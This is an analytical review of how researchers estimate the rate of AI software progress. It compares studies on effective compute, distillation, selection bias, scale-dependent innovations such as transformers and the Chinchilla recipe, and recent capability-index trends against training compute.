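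All the central estimates of software progress exceed the growth in hardware price-performance, which is about 1.5 times a year. Whether software also contributes more than the growth in training compute depends on which estimate is right. With training compute growing 5 times a year, if software improves 3 times a year, effective compute grows 15-fold and software supplies 41% of the doublings. If software improves 10 times a year, effective compute grows 50-fold and software supplies 59%.

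### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, step by step

Ho's review for Epoch AI offers a check that doesn't need a large dataset, comparing the MMLU scores of a single matched pair of models, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. MMLU is the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Ho estimates how much compute older methods would have needed to reach the newer model's higher score, using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's GPT models that don't reason at length. From the resulting compute saving, he gets software progress of around 2 to 5 times a year.

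To illustrate the calculation with invented scores, suppose the newer model scores 40 percentage points higher, and each tenfold increase in compute added 20 points among the GPT models. The older methods would then have needed two tenfold increases, or 100 times the compute, to match it. The two models came out about 5.2 years apart, so the yearly factor is 100^(1/5.2), or 2.4. If a tenfold increase in compute had added only 12 points, the older methods would have needed about 2,200 times the compute, and the yearly factor would be 4.4.

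Compounded over about five years, Ho's estimate of 2 to 5 times a year gives a total saving of between 40 and 4,000 times. The high total is a hundred times the low one, a gap that is easy to miss when the estimate is given as an annual rate.

The estimate has biases in both directions. Later GPT models had better software as well as more compute, so their scores rose faster than extra compute alone would have raised them. This makes the older methods look better than they were, so the estimated saving is too small. Distillation, tuning to the exam or extra inference compute may also have raised the newer model's score, as in any matched pair, which would make the estimated saving too large.

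### How the estimates go wrong

**Too few models and one-sided errors.** A handful of models can distort a trend, as they do at a score of 45 in Scher's data. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach that score, in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. The difference arose because xAI had used far more compute than the score required, not because software had improved tenfold in a week.

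Shah argued that such models, including Llama 3.1 405B, caused the high result. Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and the Llama model. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so Shah withdrew that part of his objection. He still thought the estimate was too high, but agreed that 3× a year was too low for this kind of progress.

Keeping only the models with the least compute causes a subtler problem. A model whose compute is underestimated tenfold will probably end up on the line, while one whose compute is overestimated tenfold usually drops out, so the errors don't cancel. An early version of Scher's analysis estimated an improvement of about 200 times a year because a few models had wrong compute figures in the database. One way to detect the problem is to remove each model in turn, refit the line and see how far the slope moves.

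Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates of model size and training data. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain, but found that their main pattern held without them. Scher left out models with poor estimates, such as OpenAI's o1, which might otherwise have replaced Grok 3 at the start of a line. Scher's median is 13 times a year with only the most reliable compute estimates, 16 with the next grade included, and 70 with all of them.

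The augmented scaling law assumes that all developers have the same software efficiency in a given year. Whitfill (2025) objected in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories differ, and that they choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If laboratories with weaker methods compensate with more data, data looks less useful than it is. The fit then attributes improvements from larger datasets to the passage of time, and overstates software progress. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit understates software progress.

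Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, setting the true growth rate of data efficiency to 45% a year. The measured rate was 93% when the correlation between the quality of a laboratory's methods and the size of its dataset was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. It is unclear which case applies, but some evidence suggests that the study overstated progress. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent on data, whereas the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. Since the growth rate of data efficiency is the yearly trend divided by β, the study overstated progress about ninefold by Whitfill's first rough calculation.

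The factor of nine applies to the continuous growth rate. A gain of 2.7 times a year corresponds to a rate of about 0.99, and a ninth of that is 0.11, or a gain of 1.12 times a year. At that rate, software would be improving more slowly than hardware.

A correction that large is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training datasets have grown 2.5 times a year. With β at 0.37, this growth alone would have cut the loss by 29% a year in Whitfill's simplified model, which leaves out the number of parameters. The 2024 estimates imply that larger datasets and better software together cut the loss by only about 7% a year, so software would have had to get worse. Selection may explain part of the gap between the two values of β, but something else must explain the rest. The 2024 study attributes it to the scale of the models in its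 data.

**Tuning to the benchmarks.** If developers increasingly train models for the tests in an index, scores rise faster than general ability, which inflates the estimate of software progress. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' scores on benchmarks whose results developers publicise with their scores on benchmarks developers don't. Models scored only 0.12 capability units higher on the publicised ones, which could be due to chance. Still, at k = 0.168, a difference of 0.12 is equivalent to about doubling the training compute. If it had built up in a single year, that year's measured sixfold gain would really have been about threefold. If it had built up over several years, the effect on each year's gain would be much smaller. The test also can't detect tuning that raises scores on both groups of benchmarks.

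The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the initial learning from large amounts of text, so it misses any gains from post-training, the stages that follow. The Epoch AI review lists estimated gains of 5 to 30 times for individual post-training methods, and of roughly 10 times for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests.

Studies that use benchmark scores have the opposite problem. The scores include the benefits of post-training, but the compute figures usually leave out the compute it used. If a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and as much again for post-training, counting only the pre-training makes the model look twice as efficient as it is. Scher thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of models in the data, though Grok 4 used a lot.

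Estimates based on training compute also leave out the compute a model uses to reason during a test. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out 7.5 months later and did better with an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 47-fold reduction per year. But it also wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index's tests, and some of its advantage came from that extra reasoning. Without it, the two underlying models were about equally capable on a different set of tests.

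Distillation can produce the largest apparent savings in compute. DistilBERT, a compact language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capability with 3% of the training compute. If a researcher counts only the smaller model, software efficiency appears to have improved 33-fold. But nobody could have trained DistilBERT this way without first training BERT. The two together used 103% of BERT's compute, so the first developer to reach that level of capability saved no compute. Distillation does save compute for anyone who already has the larger model and wants a second one that needs less compute.

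Excluding distilled models would address this, but developers often don't disclose which models are distilled. OpenAI may have trained even o3, a leading reasoning model of 2025, partly on the outputs of the larger GPT-4.5. The same problem arises with synthetic data, which is training text written by another model.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Whether to count distilled models depends on the purpose of the estimate. Scher distinguishes the rate at which developers catch up with a known capability from the rate at which better software advances the most capable models. The catch-up rate is relatively easy to measure, because someone has already reached the capability and researchers can check how little compute later models needed to match it. A government could use this rate to estimate how soon a small laboratory could reproduce a dangerous capability. The laboratory would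 have earlier models to help it, so Scher includes distilled models in the catch-up rate.

At the frontier, software progress should be measured by how much more capability the leading developers get from a given amount of compute because their software has improved. They have no earlier model at that level to distill from. Researchers usually estimate the rate of this progress by extrapolating from small experiments, which works only if better software gives the same gain at every scale.

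Catching up is probably faster, because followers can learn from the leader's outputs, know that the goal is attainable, and sometimes know how the leader attained it. The gap is clear in data from Mertens and colleagues. The least compute that any major developer used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold, from about 10²³·¹ FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10²¹·⁴ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The data end little more than two years after the first of these results, so the fall was at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, the total fall was about 8,000-fold.

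Extra training compute contributed most to the improvement among the top-scoring models. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best-scoring models of the first and last periods, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold and the corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues measure the rise in score as 2.5 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Extra compute accounts for 2.9, more than the whole increase. Shared progress adds 0.7, and the difference between the two developers adds 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model of its time, which subtracts 1.3.

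This comparison depends on two models, one of which used compute unusually inefficiently. Ho and colleagues tracked the frontier across more models, including reasoning models, and found a much larger contribution from software. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and they estimated that software contributed about 0.3 units of that, or a little over half. As a check, they compared models released at different times with about the same training compute. Capability rose by a median of 0.4 units a year, though estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 across compute levels. These figures all depend on an uncertain capability scale, but they support a substantial role for software at the frontier.

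The growth identity uses the rate at which software improves for frontier models. Multiplying Scher's median of 16-fold a year by fivefold annual growth in training compute would imply that the effective compute of leading models grows 80-fold a year. If the 16 largely reflects smaller models learning from larger ones, most of that growth would not be real.

### Better data as the source of the gains

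Rates of this size are surprising given the changes developers have made to their algorithms. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If software efficiency had grown 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs are recognisably similar, though DeepSeek-V3 uses different versions of several components and activates only part of its network for each token. It is hard to see how those changes could add up to a factor of a million.

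Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the difference, drawing on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge. Early language models learned from barely cleaned web pages. Developers now filter their data heavily, choose the mix of sources carefully and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do. A model that sees many clear worked solutions to mathematics problems can learn to solve such problems with far less compute than one that learns from random web pages. Millidge's examples include Microsoft's Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic text.

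Spending on data fits this explanation. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Some of that money pays for reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. Developers probably wouldn't pay so much if better data made little difference, but the spending alone doesn't show how large the difference is.

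The statistical evidence is weaker. The 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes most of the algorithmic gain to more efficient use of data and little to more efficient use of parameters. For the step from an early neural network of 2012 to GPT-3, for example, it attributes 16.8% of the improvement to data efficiency, 2.1% to parameter efficiency, and the rest to larger models and datasets. But small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes made parameter efficiency the larger contributor. The study's formula also can't distinguish better data from algorithms that learn more from the same data, since either makes a dataset behave as if it were larger.

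Some results count against data as the whole explanation. When Ho and colleagues removed the distilled models they could identify, which learn from other models' outputs, their central estimate rose from 5 times a year to 6. It should have fallen sharply if distillation were the main source of progress. The sample may still include undisclosed distillation and synthetic data, so the comparison can't rule the explanation out. Ho thinks that data quality and the greater benefit of some algorithms at larger scale both matter, but that it's unclear whether the two together account for the measured rates.

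Researchers could separate the contributions of network design and data more directly by training the old and new designs on both the old and the new data, at several levels of compute, and comparing all four combinations. Suppose the new design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 on the old data, the new data reduce it by a factor of 100 with the old design, and both together reduce it by a factor of 1,000. Data would then account for two-thirds of the gain in logarithmic terms. If both together reduced it by a factor of 5,000, the remaining factor of 5 would come from the new design making better use of the new data, and could not be attributed to either alone.

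## Testing whether software gains depend on more compute

AI software could keep becoming more efficient after developers stop adding compute if the gains come from researchers continuing to find better methods, but progress would stall if the gains come from a few old discoveries that save more in ever larger training runs. We can't tell which is true from the yearly rates in the previous section, because compute rose throughout the years they cover.

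Software progress can depend on compute in two ways. A method may save little compute in a small training run but a great deal in a large one, making it a scale-dependent innovation. Researchers may also need large experiments to find a method or check that it works, even if it then helps models of every size. Either can happen without the other. For example, a team could discover a method on a single machine that brings most of its benefit years later, in training runs thousands of times larger.

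### Comparing two methods at several scales

To test whether a gain grows with scale, researchers can train the old and the new method at several sizes:

1. Use the same data and the same measure of loss for both methods.
2. Train each method at several sizes, and tune its settings at each size.
3. For each amount of compute, keep the lowest loss that each method reached.
4. Subtract the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, and plot the rest against compute, with both axes logarithmic. Each method's points usually lie close to a straight line.
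5. Measure the horizontal distance between the lines, which is the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain.

If the two methods' lines are parallel, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's line falls more steeply, the gain grows with compute. A comparison at a single size can't distinguish these cases.

Poor tuning can make a software gain appear to depend on scale when it doesn't. The best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, changes with the size of the network. If researchers tune the new method at every size but the old one only at the smallest, the old method falls behind as the networks grow because its learning rate no longer suits them.

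### The changes behind the gain in language models

Gundlach and colleagues used this test to find out which changes produced the 22,000-fold gain estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with ablations, which remove one component of a system to see how much worse it gets. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a small version of the network design behind today's language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative. They then measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

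| Modern component | Gain over the older alternative |
|---|---|
| Activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer) | 1.17× |
| Encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Schedule for lowering the learning rate | Under 1.05× |
| Optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) | 1.67× |

Together these components saved less than their individual figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of them at once to approximate the 2017 transformer. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the reverted one, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55 times. The older components worked better with one another than any of them did in a modern network, so lists that give each innovation its own multiplier tend to overstate the total gain.

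Before 2017, the leading language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. A transformer compares the tokens in a passage directly with one another. At the small scale of the ablations, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test some other improvements: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that activate only some of their parts for each token. Including rough published estimates for these raises the total to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

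To look for the rest of the gains, they ran scaling experiments on the same web text, using transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a line to each family's results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The part of the loss that more compute can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. An approximation of the 2017 transformer had an exponent of −0.089, close to that of the modern one. The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers therefore grew with compute, while the gains from later refinements mostly did not.

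### Extending the lines to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from LSTM to modern transformer, which is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's at the same loss. The gain was 7.9 at the higher of two losses and 29 at the lower. On their fitted line, reaching the lower loss takes 27.3 times as much transformer compute as reaching the higher one, so the gain grows as the transformer's compute raised to the power log(29/7.9) / log(27.3), or about 0.39. The ratio of the two slopes, 0.093 / 0.067, gives the same result. It is 1.39, the exponent for the LSTM's compute, and dividing by the transformer's compute subtracts 1.

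The lower loss corresponds to about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, about 380,000 times as much. Raising 380,000 to the power 0.39 gives 150, and multiplying that by 29 gives a gain of over 4,000. Their own figure for the modern transformer is only about 1,700, because they extrapolate from the line for the 2017 transformer and then apply a constant factor of 1.3 for later refinements. A difference of 0.004 between two slopes more than halves the estimated gain.

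Gundlach and colleagues fitted the lines over little more than one order of magnitude of compute, then extrapolated them almost five orders of magnitude beyond the data. By the usual approximation, the largest transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 budget is 65,000 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues count a second change whose benefit depends on scale, in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training data. Under a recipe that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the network 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" recipe would increase both about tenfold. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the newer recipe saves very little compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at the 2023 budget.

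| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017 transformer, with the 2020 recipe | 352× | 72% |
| 2020 recipe to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. That share is more reliable than the total. If the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total would range from 485 to 35,860.

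The total has also changed between versions of the paper. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites 21,400 from an early version. A conference listing by Gundlach and colleagues gives 6,930. Part of the drop comes from a change of endpoint, because the early version extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the 2025 level according to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The current fits would give about 8,000 at that endpoint. In all three versions, scale-dependent changes account for around nine-tenths of the gain.

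The results may also be too pessimistic about LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates for both designs and chose the LSTM variant that did best, but researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. A better way to scale LSTMs would narrow their gap with transformers.

### Measured progress without new methods

If software gains depend on compute scale, the measured yearly rate of software progress depends on the baseline. Suppose every developer adopted the same transformer in 2017 and nobody improved it afterwards. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. These larger runs would have increased the transformer's advantage over an LSTM by about 63% a year, even though software would have made no progress relative to the 2017 transformer.

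This could explain much of the trend in the 2024 study, which assumed that efficiency rises with time and not with compute. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, defends the study, arguing that its data include models from different years with similar compute, so the fit should show no progress if later models did no better for the same compute. That is right in principle, but compute and time rose together so closely that the data can barely separate their effects. Ho, the study's lead author, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that scale dependence may explain much of the measured gain.

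Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total software gain of perhaps 20-fold over about a decade at the small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Moore's law would give a 32-fold gain over ten years, so at that scale software improved more slowly than chips.

The share of scale-dependent changes could be higher than 88%. Gundlach and colleagues assign a constant gain of 2 to mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Forethought cites two later studies in which this gain rises with compute, although their estimates of its size conflict, with one finding a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Counting the gain of 2 as scale-dependent, even without increasing it, would raise the share from 88% to 97%.

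### Small experiments with GPT-2

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also asked which innovations need large amounts of compute. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm until compute is high. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. They estimated gains of about 1.7 times each for two compute-independent advances, layer normalisation (a rescaling step) and rotary position encoding.

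The pattern suggests that the largest advances are those that need scale. But most of these estimates compare an old and a new method at a single scale, so they can't show whether the gain grows with scale. Sanderson and colleagues classified the advances largely by reasoning about how each method works. They consider the transformer impractical at low compute, for example, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found it 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM in tiny networks.

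Sanderson and colleagues then trained two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They counted how many steps each variant needed to match the final loss of an unmodified baseline.

| Method | Assigned class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
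| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Last three combined | Compute-independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The combined gain of about 3.5 is the paper's main evidence that software can improve without more compute. It shows that useful methods exist at small scale, but it fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. By the paper's definition, a compute-independent gain should have stayed about the same. The drop may not reflect a real trend, because the two sizes are close together and Sanderson and colleagues stopped training early (a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000 steps).

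The results for the compute-dependent methods are weaker still. Both improved from harmful in the smaller model to roughly neutral in the larger one. The larger model's reported gains, 0.93 and 0.96, also conflict with its reported losses. Both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1. Multi-query attention is also mainly meant to save memory when a trained model runs, which a test of training efficiency doesn't measure.

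### How much compute discovery takes

Josephson (2025), a co-author of the paper, concludes in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. This doesn't follow from the paper's classification, which concerns the scale at which a method helps. Sanderson and colleagues themselves note that researchers may first identify a compute-dependent method in small experiments.

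The transformer is the clearest counterexample. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calculates that all the training runs reported in the original transformer paper used a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that much computation in a little over a day. The discovery that accounts for most of the scale-dependent gain therefore took little compute.

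Small experiments can reveal that a method is scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips that Nvidia launched in 2017, and the two lines already had different slopes. Researchers who fit such lines could identify a promising method before anyone trains a large model with it, though they would have to assume that the lines stay straight at larger scales.

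The change to the Chinchilla recipe was much harder to find. At 10²⁰ FLOP the two recipes perform almost equally, so a comparison at that scale would have shown little reason to switch. Later research attributes the error in the 2020 recipe partly to the small size of the models used to derive it. Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake had done little harm before then and finding it required many massive training runs.

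Barnett studied 36 innovations used to train two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. Nine used a negligible amount, often because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and don't need a full training run to verify. Among the others, compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.86 to 3.38. This exceeds the 1.3-fold annual growth he uses for hardware price-performance, so cheaper chips don't explain all of the increase.

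Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a compute limit. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of them, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These figures omit failed experiments, preliminary work and later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much compute researchers used. They may overstate how much researchers needed, since people with plenty of compute have little reason to use less. Compute per innovation may have grown because discoveries became harder, or simply because researchers used the chips they had. Half of the innovations also did not necessarily produce half of the progress. The transformer is one of 36 innovations in Barnett's list, but it accounts for 72% of the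 gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct.

Josephson replies to a similar objection from Tom Davidson, who argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson says an experiment that a leading developer now calls small may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than most researchers could use a few years ago. If Barnett's trend continued to 2028, the median innovation among those requiring non-negligible compute would take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Freezing experiment compute at today's level could then hold back discoveries, even though that level would have been enough for earlier ones.

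### Replacing experiments with researchers

With a fixed amount of experiment compute, a developer could still hire more researchers. They could choose experiments more carefully, design smaller ones and draw more from each result. The benefit depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily research labour can take the place of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate it from a standard economic formula:

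F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose a developer increases its research labour 100-fold while compute stays fixed, and γ is one half. Effort then rises as follows:

| Elasticity σ | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35× |
| 1 | 10× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0 | None |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If developers shift strongly towards the cheaper input, compute and labour can readily replace each other. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute.

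Another version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Computing operations become cheaper every year, but frontier models grow faster, so each experiment becomes more expensive. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

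The data aren't enough to tell which version is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same every year, which is the quantity the second version is about, and they warn that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong. The first version is also in doubt. If it were correct, adjusting for training compute should have left the estimate of σ unchanged, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero.

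The value of σ also affects whether AI systems could speed up research by doing the work of human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, but Tadepalli leaves this bottleneck out of his model.

### Hanson's explanation

In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, written shortly before Grace published her 2013 survey, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a link between hardware and algorithms. He asked why the two had improved at similar rates across many areas of computing. Large companies with big internal research departments make chips, while small groups of specialists devise most algorithms, so similar rates would be a strange coincidence unless they had a common cause.

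Hanson considered several explanations and thought hardware fitted best. He suggested that researchers may always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to explore most of them. Faster machines let them try more ideas, some of which work. He later added that researchers may already know of better algorithms whose overhead makes them useless on small machines. These explanations match the two ways software can depend on compute, since researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to discoveries, and some discoveries are worthwhile only on larger machines.

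He also predicted that parallel algorithms would keep improving while progress on sequential ones would slow. His reason was that the speed of a single sequence of operations had stopped improving quickly, but the number of operations that machines could run in parallel kept rising. The shift from LSTMs to transformers fits this prediction, since an LSTM has to process tokens in order during training and a transformer can process them all at once. But this is a single case, and the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured are savings in operations, not in time.

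Recent AI is a harder test of Hanson's explanation, because most estimates of software progress exceed the growth in hardware price-performance. His argument could still hold if software progress depends on the total compute available to researchers, which has grown much faster than price-performance because spending has grown too. But higher spending also paid for more researchers and better data, so similar growth rates in compute and software would not show that compute caused the software gains.

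### Software progress at fixed compute

Byrnes argues that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning methods have improved training efficiency by less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts better data separately, along with engineering that uses more of each chip's capacity. This engineering matters, but it can't sustain exponential growth because no chip can exceed 100% of its peak speed. Some of it only offsets losses that appear as clusters grow. Counting that part as software progress and then multiplying by the growth in compute would count the same gain twice.

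As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a recent language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat seven years later costs $73, about 600 times less. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware and the remaining factor of 100 to software, which he splits into factors of 5 for learning methods, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. This split is a guess, and Byrnes says he is not an expert in the field, but the fall in cost is real and didn't require a large training run.

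A commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested six innovations when the field has produced more than 40. One they left out, the Muon optimiser, may alone be worth a factor of 2. A co-author replied that the paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023, the same period as the 2024 study, and that several of the missing innovations are important but came later.

The available figures for gains that don't rely on growing training runs can be put on a common yearly basis:

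| What the figure covers | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinements to the transformer, including mixture-of-experts (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2017–2023 | 2.6× | 1.2× |
| Learning methods after the transformer and Chinchilla (Byrnes) | 2018–2026 | Under 10× | Up to 1.3× |
| Network design and training at 10¹⁶ FLOP (Gundlach and colleagues) | About ten years | 20× | 1.3× |
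| The same at 10¹⁸ FLOP, from an early version (Forethought) | 2017–2025 | 155× | 1.9× |
| All software, at GPT-2's capability (Byrnes) | 2019–2026 | 100× | 1.9× |

Software has therefore improved at fixed compute, as the strong claim requires, but the first three rates are below the 1.5-fold yearly growth in hardware price-performance. The other two are higher, but almost all of the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from the one-time switch to transformers. If Byrnes's guess is right, the largest part of the gain for GPT-2's capability came from better data.

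The answer could therefore depend on training data, on which Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published by Dwarkesh Podcast, compared changes in model design with changes in training data since GPT-2 and found that data contributed more. If better data help equally at every scale, that would support the strong claim. However, Forethought cites contrary evidence from a study in which filtering the data helped small training runs but became counterproductive with enough compute.

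No comparable test exists for the training that produces reasoning models, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Forethought thinks this training probably works better at larger scale, since a small model solves too few problems to learn much from its successes, but finds no conclusive evidence. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which had such training and used about the same training compute, implies software progress of 2 to 5 times a year. This is the most favourable evidence for the strong claim, although distillation may account for some of that progress.

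Forethought also points out that scale dependence could make future progress at fixed compute either slower or faster than in the past. Progress could be slower because past rates overstate what researchers found at any fixed scale. But each increase in compute may also make new methods worthwhile, and researchers wouldn't have exhausted them when compute stopped growing. A freeze at 10³² FLOP could leave far more to discover than a freeze at 10²⁷. How quickly researchers could discover it would depend on how much they could learn from experiments smaller than frontier training runs, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree about this.

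## Comparing recent capability gains with the compute they used

AI capability has grown faster since 2024, but no public data show that training compute has also grown faster. This could be because AI has begun to improve for reasons other than larger training runs, or because developers have shifted compute from training, which researchers can often estimate, to inference, which most estimates leave out.

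### Looking for a change of slope

To compare recent gains with the compute behind them:

1. Choose a capability measure that covers the whole period, and keep only the models that set a record on release.
2. Plot their scores against release date. Use a logarithmic axis if the measure grows by multiplication, and an ordinary one if it rises by points.
3. Plot the logarithm of training compute for the same models over the same dates.
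4. Fit each series with one straight line, then with two lines that meet at a break, and check whether the break clearly improves the fit.
5. If capability has a break and training compute doesn't, plot the inference compute used per task as well.

A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. Developers rarely publish the size of their models, so researchers usually use the price of running a model in place of the number of operations.

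This method compares each series with its own past, so we don't have to assume how many points a doubling of compute should add. It can still mislead, because almost any uneven series appears to change pace if we choose where to split it after looking at the plot, and one unusually strong model at the start makes progress over the following year look slow.

### The index and the time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models that don't reason at length improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and found that progress was about 90% faster afterwards.

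Simple differences between record-setting models show where the speed-up occurred:

| From | To | Gain in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 12.5 | 14.9 |

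The first two rows contain only non-reasoning models. They improved by an average of 6 points a year, with almost no progress in the first year and much faster progress in the second, so reasoning can't explain the whole speed-up. The first year was slow partly because GPT-4 was far ahead of other models when it came out. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130.

The trend in compute growth shows no matching change. Epoch AI uses a single rate, 5 times a year, to describe the growth of training compute since 2020, and growth in the compute that chipmakers sold slowed in the year to late 2025.

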